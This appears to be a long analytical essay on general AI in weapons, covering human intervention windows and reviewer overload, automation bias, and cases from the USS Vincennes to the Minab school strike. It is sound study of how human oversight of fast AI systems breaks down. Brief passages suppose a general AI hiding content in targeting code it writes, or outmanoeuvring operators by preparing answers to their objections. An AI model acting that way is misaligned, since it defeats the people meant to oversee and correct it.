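Mutual restraint is now stable, because a state that expects its rival to restrain does worse by arming. Mutual arming is also stable, because neither state wants to restrain alone. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A, and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is *p* + 1. Restraint is better for A only if *p* is more than one half.

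Horowitz discussed such beliefs in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on deterrence and stability. He stressed how uncertain states are about what military AI can do, and how hard it is for outsiders to tell how it is programmed. A drone that waits for approval can look the same as one that doesn't. If A cannot tell which kind B has, it may assume B's drone doesn't wait, in which case *p* falls below one half even though both states would prefer restraint.

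The danger that Altmann and Sauer describe lowers the payoff when both states arm, but it doesn't necessarily stop the race. If that payoff falls from 1 to 0.5, say, it is still better than the 0 a state gets for facing an armed rival without arming, so both still arm and are worse off than before. If it fell to −1, neither would want to arm against an armed rival. But under the first table's other payoffs, each would still want to be the only one armed, because that gives it 4 rather than the 3 it gets when neither arms. In a game played once, both would hold back only if arming alone gave a state no more than it gets when neither arms.

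States can also play the same game every year. Suppose the payoffs are those of the first table, and each state holds back until it discovers that the other has armed, then arms for good. A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 each year until its rival finds out, and 1 instead of 3 from then on. Let *w* be how much a state values a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now, and let *k* be the number of years that detection takes. A state gains nothing by cheating if *w*<sup>*k*</sup> is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. This requires *w* to be at least about 0.33 if detection takes one year, but about 0.80 if it takes five, in which case only patient states will hold back.

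This argument assumes that the cheat cannot win a war outright before anyone notices. If it can, the threat of later retaliation does little to deter it. The game also treats each state as one careful decision-maker, but a defence ministry has rival services and contractors. The game still suggests that states would hold back only if even the first to have armed general AI expected it to bring more losses than gains, or if states could detect cheating quickly.

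### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the American armed forces (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", roughly the powers that the Army and Navy have to buy equipment and prepare forces. Hegseth also announced new military careers for specialists in autonomy.

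A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command. Under the team's timetable, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation from Congress, but if Congress does not act, the defense secretary may delegate existing powers instead.

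The approved mission is to work with industry to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. It calls for large numbers of cheap drones but does not mention general AI, so it is only indirect evidence that states would connect general AI to weapons. Still, a force with many more drones than operators will want something to direct them, and general models are the leading candidates. The command would also have the money and staff to install one.

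### Why armed forces might stop short

Military officers are generally wary of weapons that surprise them, because they have to know where a weapon will go before they send troops into the same area. Bob Work was reluctant to put general AI in weapons for a similar reason. A general AI's ability to improvise makes it useful in new situations, but it also means that testers can try only a small part of what it might do. Lacey, though confident, admits that such systems may be brittle and break down when they encounter something outside their training data.

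Commanders can give a weapon a good deal of autonomy and still make the plan themselves. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a NATO-backed Swedish drone chose and struck its own target in September 2026, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Armed forces mostly want an autonomous drone to reach a given area without radio and hit a given kind of target, and neither task requires broad reasoning.

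Narrow software may also do these jobs better. In the simulation with the degraded images, the general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four did worse than a specialised controller at physical tasks such as pouring and opening doors. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on letting language models operate robots, warns of long delays between commands and says the models may be less reliable than proven systems where safety is critical. Its author expects engineers to overcome both problems, and recent gains on real robots support that view. A delay of a few seconds would still make a general model too slow to defend against missiles.

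General AI could influence a weapon without running on it. Vermeer and colleagues suggested using narrow AI instead of general AI in the software that controls mobile robots. They added that a general AI might help to produce the narrow AI. Engineers could similarly have a general AI write a weapon's targeting program, test it for months and then freeze it. The finished weapon could not devise a new plan in flight. People would have to check the program for mistakes, or for anything the general AI had hidden in it, but they could do so before anyone fired the weapon.

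Hill and Gerras would reply that armed forces should find out by testing military AI against the best human experts. They propose accepting that AI cannot beat the experts only after honest attempts have repeatedly failed, which they think might take decades. That rule is sensible for research, but for deployment, armed forces should assume the AI cannot beat the experts until tests show that it can, because a weapon that fails its first real test may kill the people it was meant to protect.

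Refusals by AI companies probably won't keep general AI out of weapons either. Google left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), but the contest continued without it. Anthropic submitted a proposal even while arguing with the Pentagon about limits on the use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

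These objections are strongest against putting general AI on small weapons, where computing power is scarce, narrow software works and nobody can correct a mistake. They are much weaker at headquarters, where a ten-second delay hardly matters and staff can check the answers. So in the next few years, armed forces will most likely use general AI to propose targets and direct groups of drones, and narrow software to fly each drone to its target. General AI could then choose most of an army's targets even if it ran on none of the weapons.

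## Whether the AI would outrun its operators

The speed premise is that a general AI connected to weapons will decide and act before a person can follow. "Speed" can mean four things, and an AI may be fast in one way and slow in another.

### Four kinds of speed

Reaction time is the delay between an event and the first response to it. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode reacts faster than any sailor, although it does nothing that counts as reasoning.

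Speed of reasoning is how quickly a system works through a problem with many steps, such as finding out which of thirty fishing boats is carrying missiles. A general model might take several minutes to do that, which would be far too slow to shoot down a missile but much faster than a human staff that needs an afternoon.

The number of decisions an AI makes per minute depends on how many copies are running and how fast each one is. An armed force can raise that number by adding computers, but extra copies don't speed up any one line of thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one.

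The pace of a battle is how quickly the situation changes. It depends on distances, the speed of vehicles and weapons, and what the enemy does, and an AI controls only part of it. A siege may change little from one week to the next, but two ships firing missiles at each other may finish the fight in under a minute.

### The time available to intervene

A person can intervene in an engagement only if

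*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>transmit</sub> < *T*

Here *T* is the time between the first sign that something needs attention and the moment harm becomes irreversible. The terms on the left are the times the operator takes to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and get an order to the weapon.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 37 seconds, but the crew must launch an interceptor early enough to hit it at a safe distance. If that distance is three kilometres and the interceptor takes five seconds to get there, the crew must launch within about 27 seconds of detection. An operator who takes 4 seconds to notice the missile, 10 to understand what it is, 8 to decide and 2 to send the order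 needs 24 seconds, which leaves three to spare. If the missile flies lower and the radar detects it only at 15 kilometres, the crew has less than 13 seconds to launch, which is too little time for the same operator.

Nothing in this sum depends on how fast the ship's AI thinks, because the enemy's missile sets the deadline.

Real crews have worked within tighter time limits. The American vice admiral Brad Cooper told CBS, in an interview quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, that a Houthi missile in the Red Sea took about 75 seconds from launch to impact. A destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. According to Task & Purpose, the crew of the USS Carney had to detect a missile and choose how to engage it within seconds. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reported that four American warships had still shot down more than a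 dozen Houthi ballistic missiles. But these crews had trained for one kind of threat and had only a few possible responses, so they needed little time to understand the situation. An officer judging an unfamiliar plan from a general AI would have neither advantage.

A person who wants to stop the AI has a different deadline, the moment its weapon hits. Suppose the AI mistakes an airliner for an enemy aircraft and launches an interceptor at it when it is 25 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres per second. If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, the two meet after 20 seconds. The operator from the earlier example needs 24 seconds, so the order to abort comes too late. An AI that took a minute rather than a millisecond to choose its target would give the operator more time only if the operator could see what it was about to do before the launch.

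Transmission alone can also determine whether the AI outruns its operators. An order sent through a high-altitude satellite takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and jamming can block it entirely.

Evidence also goes out of date. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated swarm of drones and ground robots that needs human authorisation for its missions. The system took about 11 seconds from a first observation to identify a candidate threat. The evidence for each threat had an expiry time, after which authorisation had no effect. This rule is sensible because the threat may have moved, but it means the operator has a deadline even when no missile is in the air.

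Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people cannot directly supervise autonomous systems because the systems act faster than people react and are often hard to understand. An operator has little time to respond to a fast system and needs more of it when the system is hard to understand, so engineers could solve either problem and still leave the operator too late to intervene.

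### Two hundred drones and one reviewer

An AI that directs many machines can produce more decisions than people can review, even when each machine is slow. Suppose it directs 200 drones and each proposes one engagement every two minutes, for a total of 100 proposals a minute. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, the force needs 50 reviewers working without a break. Even 50 would be too few in practice, because proposals would come in bursts and reviewers with no spare time could never clear the backlog.

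A single reviewer would have 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6 seconds per proposal, which is enough time to press a button but not to study a picture. People in this position are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Letting the drones attack unless somebody objects gets rid of the queue, but attacks then continue until a stop order gets through. Suppose the operator notices that the AI is mistaking ambulances for troop carriers, and the order takes 15 seconds to reach the drones and take effect. At 100 engagements a minute, 25 more would go ahead in that time. Cutting the delay to three seconds would still let five through. Extra staff might spot the mistake sooner, but they would not make the order travel any faster.

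If each drone in this example had its own pilot, the pilot would have two minutes for each decision, which is usually enough. People fall behind because there are 200 drones and far fewer operators.

According to *GURU* (2026), one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds in field studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but the person's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. In Small Wars Journal, Lacey mentions a DARPA finding that one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and a Chinese announcement that one soldier could control 200. Giving a swarm its tasks is much less work than judging each of its attacks, so these figures don't show that anybody could review 100 engagements a minute.

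Lacey writes that the Maven system made American targeting five times faster and that adding Claude made it another ten times faster, which would make it fifty times faster in all. If a headquarters produced targets fifty times faster and the same officers checked them, they could spend only a fiftieth as long on each one.

### A thousandfold advantage

Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagined a copy of a human brain running ten thousand times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds, and if a friend dropped a teacup, it would watch the cup fall towards the carpet for what would feel like several hours.

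Even a thousandfold advantage would be enormous in a war. One minute for the operator would be 1,000 minutes for the AI, or nearly 17 hours of thought. The AI could think for more than eight hours during a reviewer's 30 seconds on one proposal, and for more than ten during the missile's 37-second flight. It could anticipate the operator's objections, prepare an answer to each, and work out other plans in case the operator refused. The operator could question the AI and hear back immediately, but could never give the answer as much thought as the AI had.

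Measured speed advantages are much smaller. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat tasks with a robot dog that teams of Anthropic employees had attempted a year earlier. The model was about 20 times faster than the fastest team. Anthropic reports that the faster team needed 181 minutes for the four tasks both teams completed, and that the model kept its large lead even though a researcher had to approve its commands. At that speed, an AI does 20 minutes of human work in one minute, which is enough to draft a plan but far less than 17 hours.

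How much faster these models are than people also depends on the task. These tasks involved writing software, which language models do quickly. When Berman and colleagues had models from the same family move a robot's joints directly, each command took several seconds.

### Flight times and slow models

The main objection to the speed premise is that faster thinking does not make vehicles or munitions move faster. Bostrom's fast mind could study the falling teacup for what felt like hours, but the hand it needed to catch the cup would move no faster than before. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes more than five minutes to cover ten kilometres, however quickly its AI chose the destination.

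In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal*, Zhan, Hong and colleagues (2026) came close to testing what faster thought would achieve. They gave general models 18 tasks with a pair of simulated robot arms, such as catching a falling cup or turning off the heat before milk boils over. The simulation kept running while the models thought, and every combination of model and control software scored zero. People who steered the same arms scored 85.4%. One of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, took an average of 12 to 131 seconds per decision, depending on the control software.

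The researchers then counted only a tenth or a hundredth of the models' thinking time. The best combination scored 36% with the tenfold speed-up and 51% with the hundredfold one, both well below what people scored at normal speed. Some of the time saved went to waste. In one pair of attempts at picking an object off a conveyor belt, the faster run saved 3.2 seconds of computing but spent 4.4 seconds longer moving, because the model took extra looks and repositioned the arm. It therefore ordered the gripper to close later than it had in the slower run.

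In these tests people were faster than the general AI, the opposite of what the speed premise predicts. The gap may close quickly, though. Playground calculates that at the recent pace of improvement, the best general model's time for each hard task on real robots would fall from half an hour to about three minutes within a year, purely because the model would fail less often. That would still be too slow to respond to a falling cup.

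Models built to control robots are far quicker. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists eight control models that respond in about 100 to 330 milliseconds, or three to ten times a second. *ω-0* (2026), a model for humanoid robots, takes about 140 milliseconds. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) describes how engineers sped up one model until it could process 30 frames of video a second, and a robot using it caught a falling pen every time.

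Those figures cover only the model's computing. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measures the delays before and after it. The camera and its connection added about 51 milliseconds, the model took 62, and the robot needed another 15 to start moving. The total from event to movement was about 128 milliseconds, roughly half the time a person takes to react to an expected signal.

The delay also depends on the computer. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports that, on one robot arm, the round trip for the same model and task ranged from 111 milliseconds to 3.65 seconds depending on the computing set-up. A cheap drone with a weak processor could easily be at the slow end. Even small delays can reduce success when the target moves. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *VLALagBench* that adding a tenth of a second cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, although the target was moving at only ten centimetres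 a second. On another task, success fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. The missile in the earlier example travels 68 metres in a tenth of a second.

A weapon could combine slow reasoning with quick reactions. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a robot system with two modules that run in parallel. One interprets the scene and the instruction. The other moves the robot at every step, using the latest finished interpretation instead of waiting for a new one. An armed drone built this way could react in milliseconds, but it might also briefly keep attacking a vehicle based on an interpretation that the slower module was about to revise.

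A general AI can also reason in advance and put the result into a program. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a model had to enter a code before it expired. In one attempt, it wrote a short program that made a series of movements and finished the task in 1.4 seconds without consulting the model again. A general AI could similarly spend an hour writing rules for a group of drones. During an attack, the drones would follow those rules faster than anybody could intervene, even if the AI itself reasoned slowly.

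A weapon's flight time gives people time to judge an engagement only if the target is settled before launch or the weapon must get approval before it strikes. A drone that flies for five minutes may choose its target only in the last two seconds, once it can see which vehicles are in the area. The operator has five minutes to reconsider sending the drone but only two seconds to object to its choice of target.

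### Plans that take longer to read than to carry out

Slow vehicles also don't help if a person needs even longer to understand what the vehicles are doing. Suppose a general AI takes ten minutes to plan strikes on 200 targets, and the missiles would take half an hour to arrive. An officer who spends two minutes on each target needs six hours and 40 minutes to check the list. Twenty officers could finish in 20 minutes, but each would examine only ten targets, and none would know whether the whole plan made sense. For example, it might cut off an enemy's retreat when the government wanted the enemy to withdraw.

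The AI may change the plan while the officers are still reading it. If it revises the plan every ten minutes as new reports come in, they will always be checking an old version. They could ask for a list of changes, but a small change can have large effects. For example, moving a strike by an hour might put it in the middle of a school day.

Lacey imagines thousands of swarms fighting at once in the air, at sea and on land, and concludes, "No human can track this fight, never mind control it." He calls the point at which combat outruns human thought the "battlefield singularity", and expects the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to shrink to microseconds. That is believable for computers attacking other computers but wrong for the drones in his scenario, which still have to fly to their targets, and he does not separate the two cases. His point about how much is happening is sounder,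 because thousands of slow events can together be too much for a staff to follow even if no single event is.

Still, people don't always need to understand a whole plan to find a reason to stop it. An officer can see in seconds that a target list includes a hospital or that a route crosses a neutral border, and ordinary software could flag both. Generals already approve plans they haven't checked line by line, because they know the staff who wrote them. With a general AI, they would often rely on a summary that the AI itself wrote.

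### Where the premise holds

The AI would most clearly outrun its operators in cyberwar, where Scharre saw no travel time to slow the fighting. Even an AI that thinks for a minute before acting leaves people too little time to intervene if they first learn of its decision from the result.

It also holds for last-ditch missile defence, although there narrow software outruns the operator. If a general AI had written that software, people would have had a chance to intervene before it was used.

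Whether a drone swarm would outrun its operators depends mostly on staffing. A person can follow one drone that proposes an attack every two minutes, but not 200 such drones. An armed force that wanted a person to review every engagement could hire more reviewers, use fewer drones or make the drones wait. It might reject all three options as too great a disadvantage in a war, but the AI's speed would not prevent it from using them.

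An AI would not outrun its operators in a long-range strike on a fixed target. A cruise missile that flies 500 kilometres at 240 metres per second takes about 35 minutes. A commander who learns halfway that the target is a school can still call off the strike, if the missile can receive the order. If the AI may pick a new target on the way, the commander loses most of that time. Underwater drones are slower still, but radio hardly penetrates seawater, so their operators may be unable to intervene regardless of how fast the AI thinks.

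Armed forces are most likely to use general AI first for planning at headquarters, which rarely has to be done in seconds. Staff can spend an hour studying a plan if their commander allows it. The AI outruns them when the commander, fearing a faster enemy, approves plans as quickly as the AI produces them, or when a plan is too large to understand even in an hour.

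## How people have fared when supervising fast machines

The supervision premise is that people do not really supervise a system if they cannot follow and interrupt it in time. Missile crews, early-warning officers and stockbrokers have all supervised systems that worked faster than they could. Some had minutes to act and still made the wrong decision, so lack of time explains only some of their mistakes.

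### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a civilian and military airport. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track more than a hundred objects at once. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code.

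The crew nevertheless took it for an F-14 fighter. One sailor reported a military transponder code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots could not hear, and got no reply. Sailors then called out that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis recordings show it climbing. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it off a small display and compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was going up or down.

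A US Navy captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, according to Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking American officer, who reviewed the Navy's investigation. The ship's missiles hit an airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The captain had minutes, far longer than the 9 to 15 seconds that destroyer captains had in the Red Sea. Nothing would fire without his order, so he could have stopped the attack at any point before the launch. But he misunderstood the situation, and the sailors he relied on were frightened and expected an attack. An officer who had believed the altitude readings would have had good reason to hold fire, so the case doesn't show that people should distrust machines.

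### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the two airmen aboard.

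According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and had been taught little about false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

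Ten days later, another battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had decided to shoot. The missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

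A computer can be right about nearly every aircraft and still give alarms that are often wrong. Suppose it tracks 20,000 friendly flights and 20 enemy missiles during a campaign. It recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. It produces 20 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so a crew that fires at every alarm will fire at a friendly aircraft half the time. These numbers are invented, but in the 2003 Iraq war coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties and Iraq launched very few missiles.

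The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot missile system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust its software. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent much of his career on the system, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in within seconds when it is wrong. If so, operators get worse at monitoring a machine when that is their only job.

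### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre one night in September 1983 when an alarm sounded and the word "LAUNCH" appeared on his screen. Three more launch warnings followed, and with the fifth the message changed to "MISSILE STRIKE". Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he was not certain. The satellites' computer had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the engines of American missiles. The roboticist Noel Sharkey tells the story in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, published in Scientific American.

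Petrov had only minutes, about as long as the captain of the Vincennes, but he was in a better position to doubt the warning. He said in later interviews that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. Perhaps most importantly, his doubt led to inaction, which put him in no immediate danger. If he had been wrong, his country would have lost some of its time to retaliate, whereas the Patriot crew thought a missile was heading for their own radar.

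Sharkey argues that an autonomous system would have fired given the same inputs, but that depends on its programming. A rule requiring radar confirmation before any launch would have prevented one that night. Engineers would have had to think of that rule beforehand, though, whereas Petrov thought of his reasons while the alarm was ringing. Sharkey also cites psychological research finding that people who take less than a minute to think will overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt, but the crew of the Vincennes did both with nearly four minutes available.

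### The flash crash and Knight Capital

In these military cases one machine faced one crew. Stock markets show what happens when many fast programs react to each other.

On 6 May 2010 a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The contracts were bets on the level of the American stock market. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

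The futures exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, after which the price of the contracts steadied and began to recover. Many shares kept falling for a while, and some in large companies sold for a cent. The Dow Jones index reached its low shortly after the pause, down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day, and then regained much of the loss within minutes. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to it through fake orders, which the regulators' explanation had not mentioned.

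On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost over $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that the firm no longer used, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without tracking which had already gone through. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

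Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The engineers could interrupt the system throughout the 45 minutes, but like Wiener's patient, who could move his limbs but not feel them, they did not know what they were controlling, and their intervention made the losses worse.

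Even simple programs can have this effect on each other. Sharkey describes two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs raised an out-of-print book about flies from around $50 to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed it in 2011, worked out that one program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other at 1.27 times the first's. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268, so about 55 rounds would raise it from $50 to $23.7 million. Each seller could have predicted exactly how their own program would respond to a given price, but neither knew the other's rule.

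### Flash war

Scharre's "flash war" is the military counterpart of a stock market flash crash. Two countries' autonomous weapons meet, perhaps at a tense border. One reacts to a movement or a faulty sensor reading, the other reacts to that, and the fighting escalates before any commander understands how it began. Altmann and Sauer worry that nobody could test such encounters, and their worry is well founded because both sides keep their software secret.

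Sharkey imagines this happening in 2040. A faulty sensor leads a Russian robot tank to shoot down an airliner, and within three minutes hundreds of uncrewed jets are fighting over European cities. After 22 minutes, tank swarms are approaching six capitals. The leaders cannot call them back because both sides have jammed all communications. The scenario requires both armies to have decided in peacetime to let their weapons cross a border without human approval, which would be very foolish. Such advance permission is more believable for interceptors, or for cyberattacks, where a government may think that waiting for approval would lose the exchange.

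The comparison with markets fails mainly because an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, so no trader loses by stopping. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, and regulators introduced halts for individual shares. No authority can halt two armies, and nobody can undo an air strike. A country could build pauses into its own weapons, but it would be the only one to stop shooting if its rival did not do the same. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners learn from small failures, whereas two countries' weapons might first interact in a crisis.

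Other differences make war safer than the market. A government can absorb the loss of a few drones without retaliating. Tanks and aircraft take time to arrive, as Scharre himself stressed, so leaders can telephone each other in the meantime. But they will have to explain an attack that they did not order and may not understand to people with good reason to disbelieve them.

### Automation bias in experiments

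Accidents are a poor guide to how often people trust machines too much, because nobody investigates the thousands of occasions when trust was right. Experiments can measure it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest one on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied the description of the adviser, for example how much testing it had been through.

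In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a great deal. The difficulty of the task and the way the AI was described also affected the results. The pattern is worrying for armed forces, since a short introductory course might move recruits from distrust to overtrust. But the experiment cannot show what a course would do, because it measured participants' knowledge rather than assigning it. The participants were also members of the public who faced no real attack.

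In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants decide whether a simulated drone should fire missiles at targets. Participants briefly saw pictures of targets with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol, identified it, and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision, although the researchers had shown them images of what a mistaken strike would do. It was reasonable for participants to take advice when they were uncertain about what they had seen, but they had no evidence that the robot's advice was any good.

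Holding people accountable for the outcome can reduce errors caused by relying too much on automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer of these errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. An officer who expected to answer only for the number of targets processed would instead have an incentive to work quickly.

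### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Early reports put the death toll at 175 or more. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, later identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reached the same figures and found that an American air strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles.

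There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible for the attack on a school in Iran. Human Rights Watch and several news organisations independently reached that conclusion, according to DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026). Within a week, the military's own initial damage assessment also indicated US responsibility, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Four months after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted the blame.

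The error probably began with an old record. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence file on it. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the file still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. The databases did contain warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war.

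AI's role in this is still disputed. According to Bloomberg's account, as summarised by EconoTimes, the Maven targeting system included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, Bloomberg's sources said, and work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

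The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, while President Trump doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. It is therefore too early to say that the school would have survived if Central Command had not used AI. Armed forces have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had misidentified the building and their databases listed the embassy at its old address.

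If Maven contributed, it was probably by increasing the pace. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Officers could have waited for someone to check a recent satellite image before approving the school as a target, since no enemy missile forced them to decide within 86 seconds, or even that day. The commanders chose the deadline, and it denied reviewers time in which they might have found the mistake.

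### The hearing of 16 September 2026

Congress took up the question of nominal supervision that autumn. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered both decision-support systems and autonomous targeting tools. It warned of the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" and listed five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university.

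Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI is increasingly used to identify and recommend targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The witnesses' concern extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly say in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Pentagon policy has neglected AI that only advises, because officials wrongly presume that people stay in charge.

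Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. An officer may check each target correctly without considering whether further strikes will help.

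The Pentagon sees the same system as an aid to judgment. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven's engineers study how people make decisions under pressure and build tools to "amplify human judgment". Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that she thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record. The magazine's article, *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, describes a tool that gives a targeting officer more data, which the officer can confirm or reject before checking the risk to civilians.

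Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares old files with new satellite images could well have caught the mistake at Minab. But the databases already contained warnings, and commanders went ahead anyway, so another warning will help only if someone has the authority and time to act on it.

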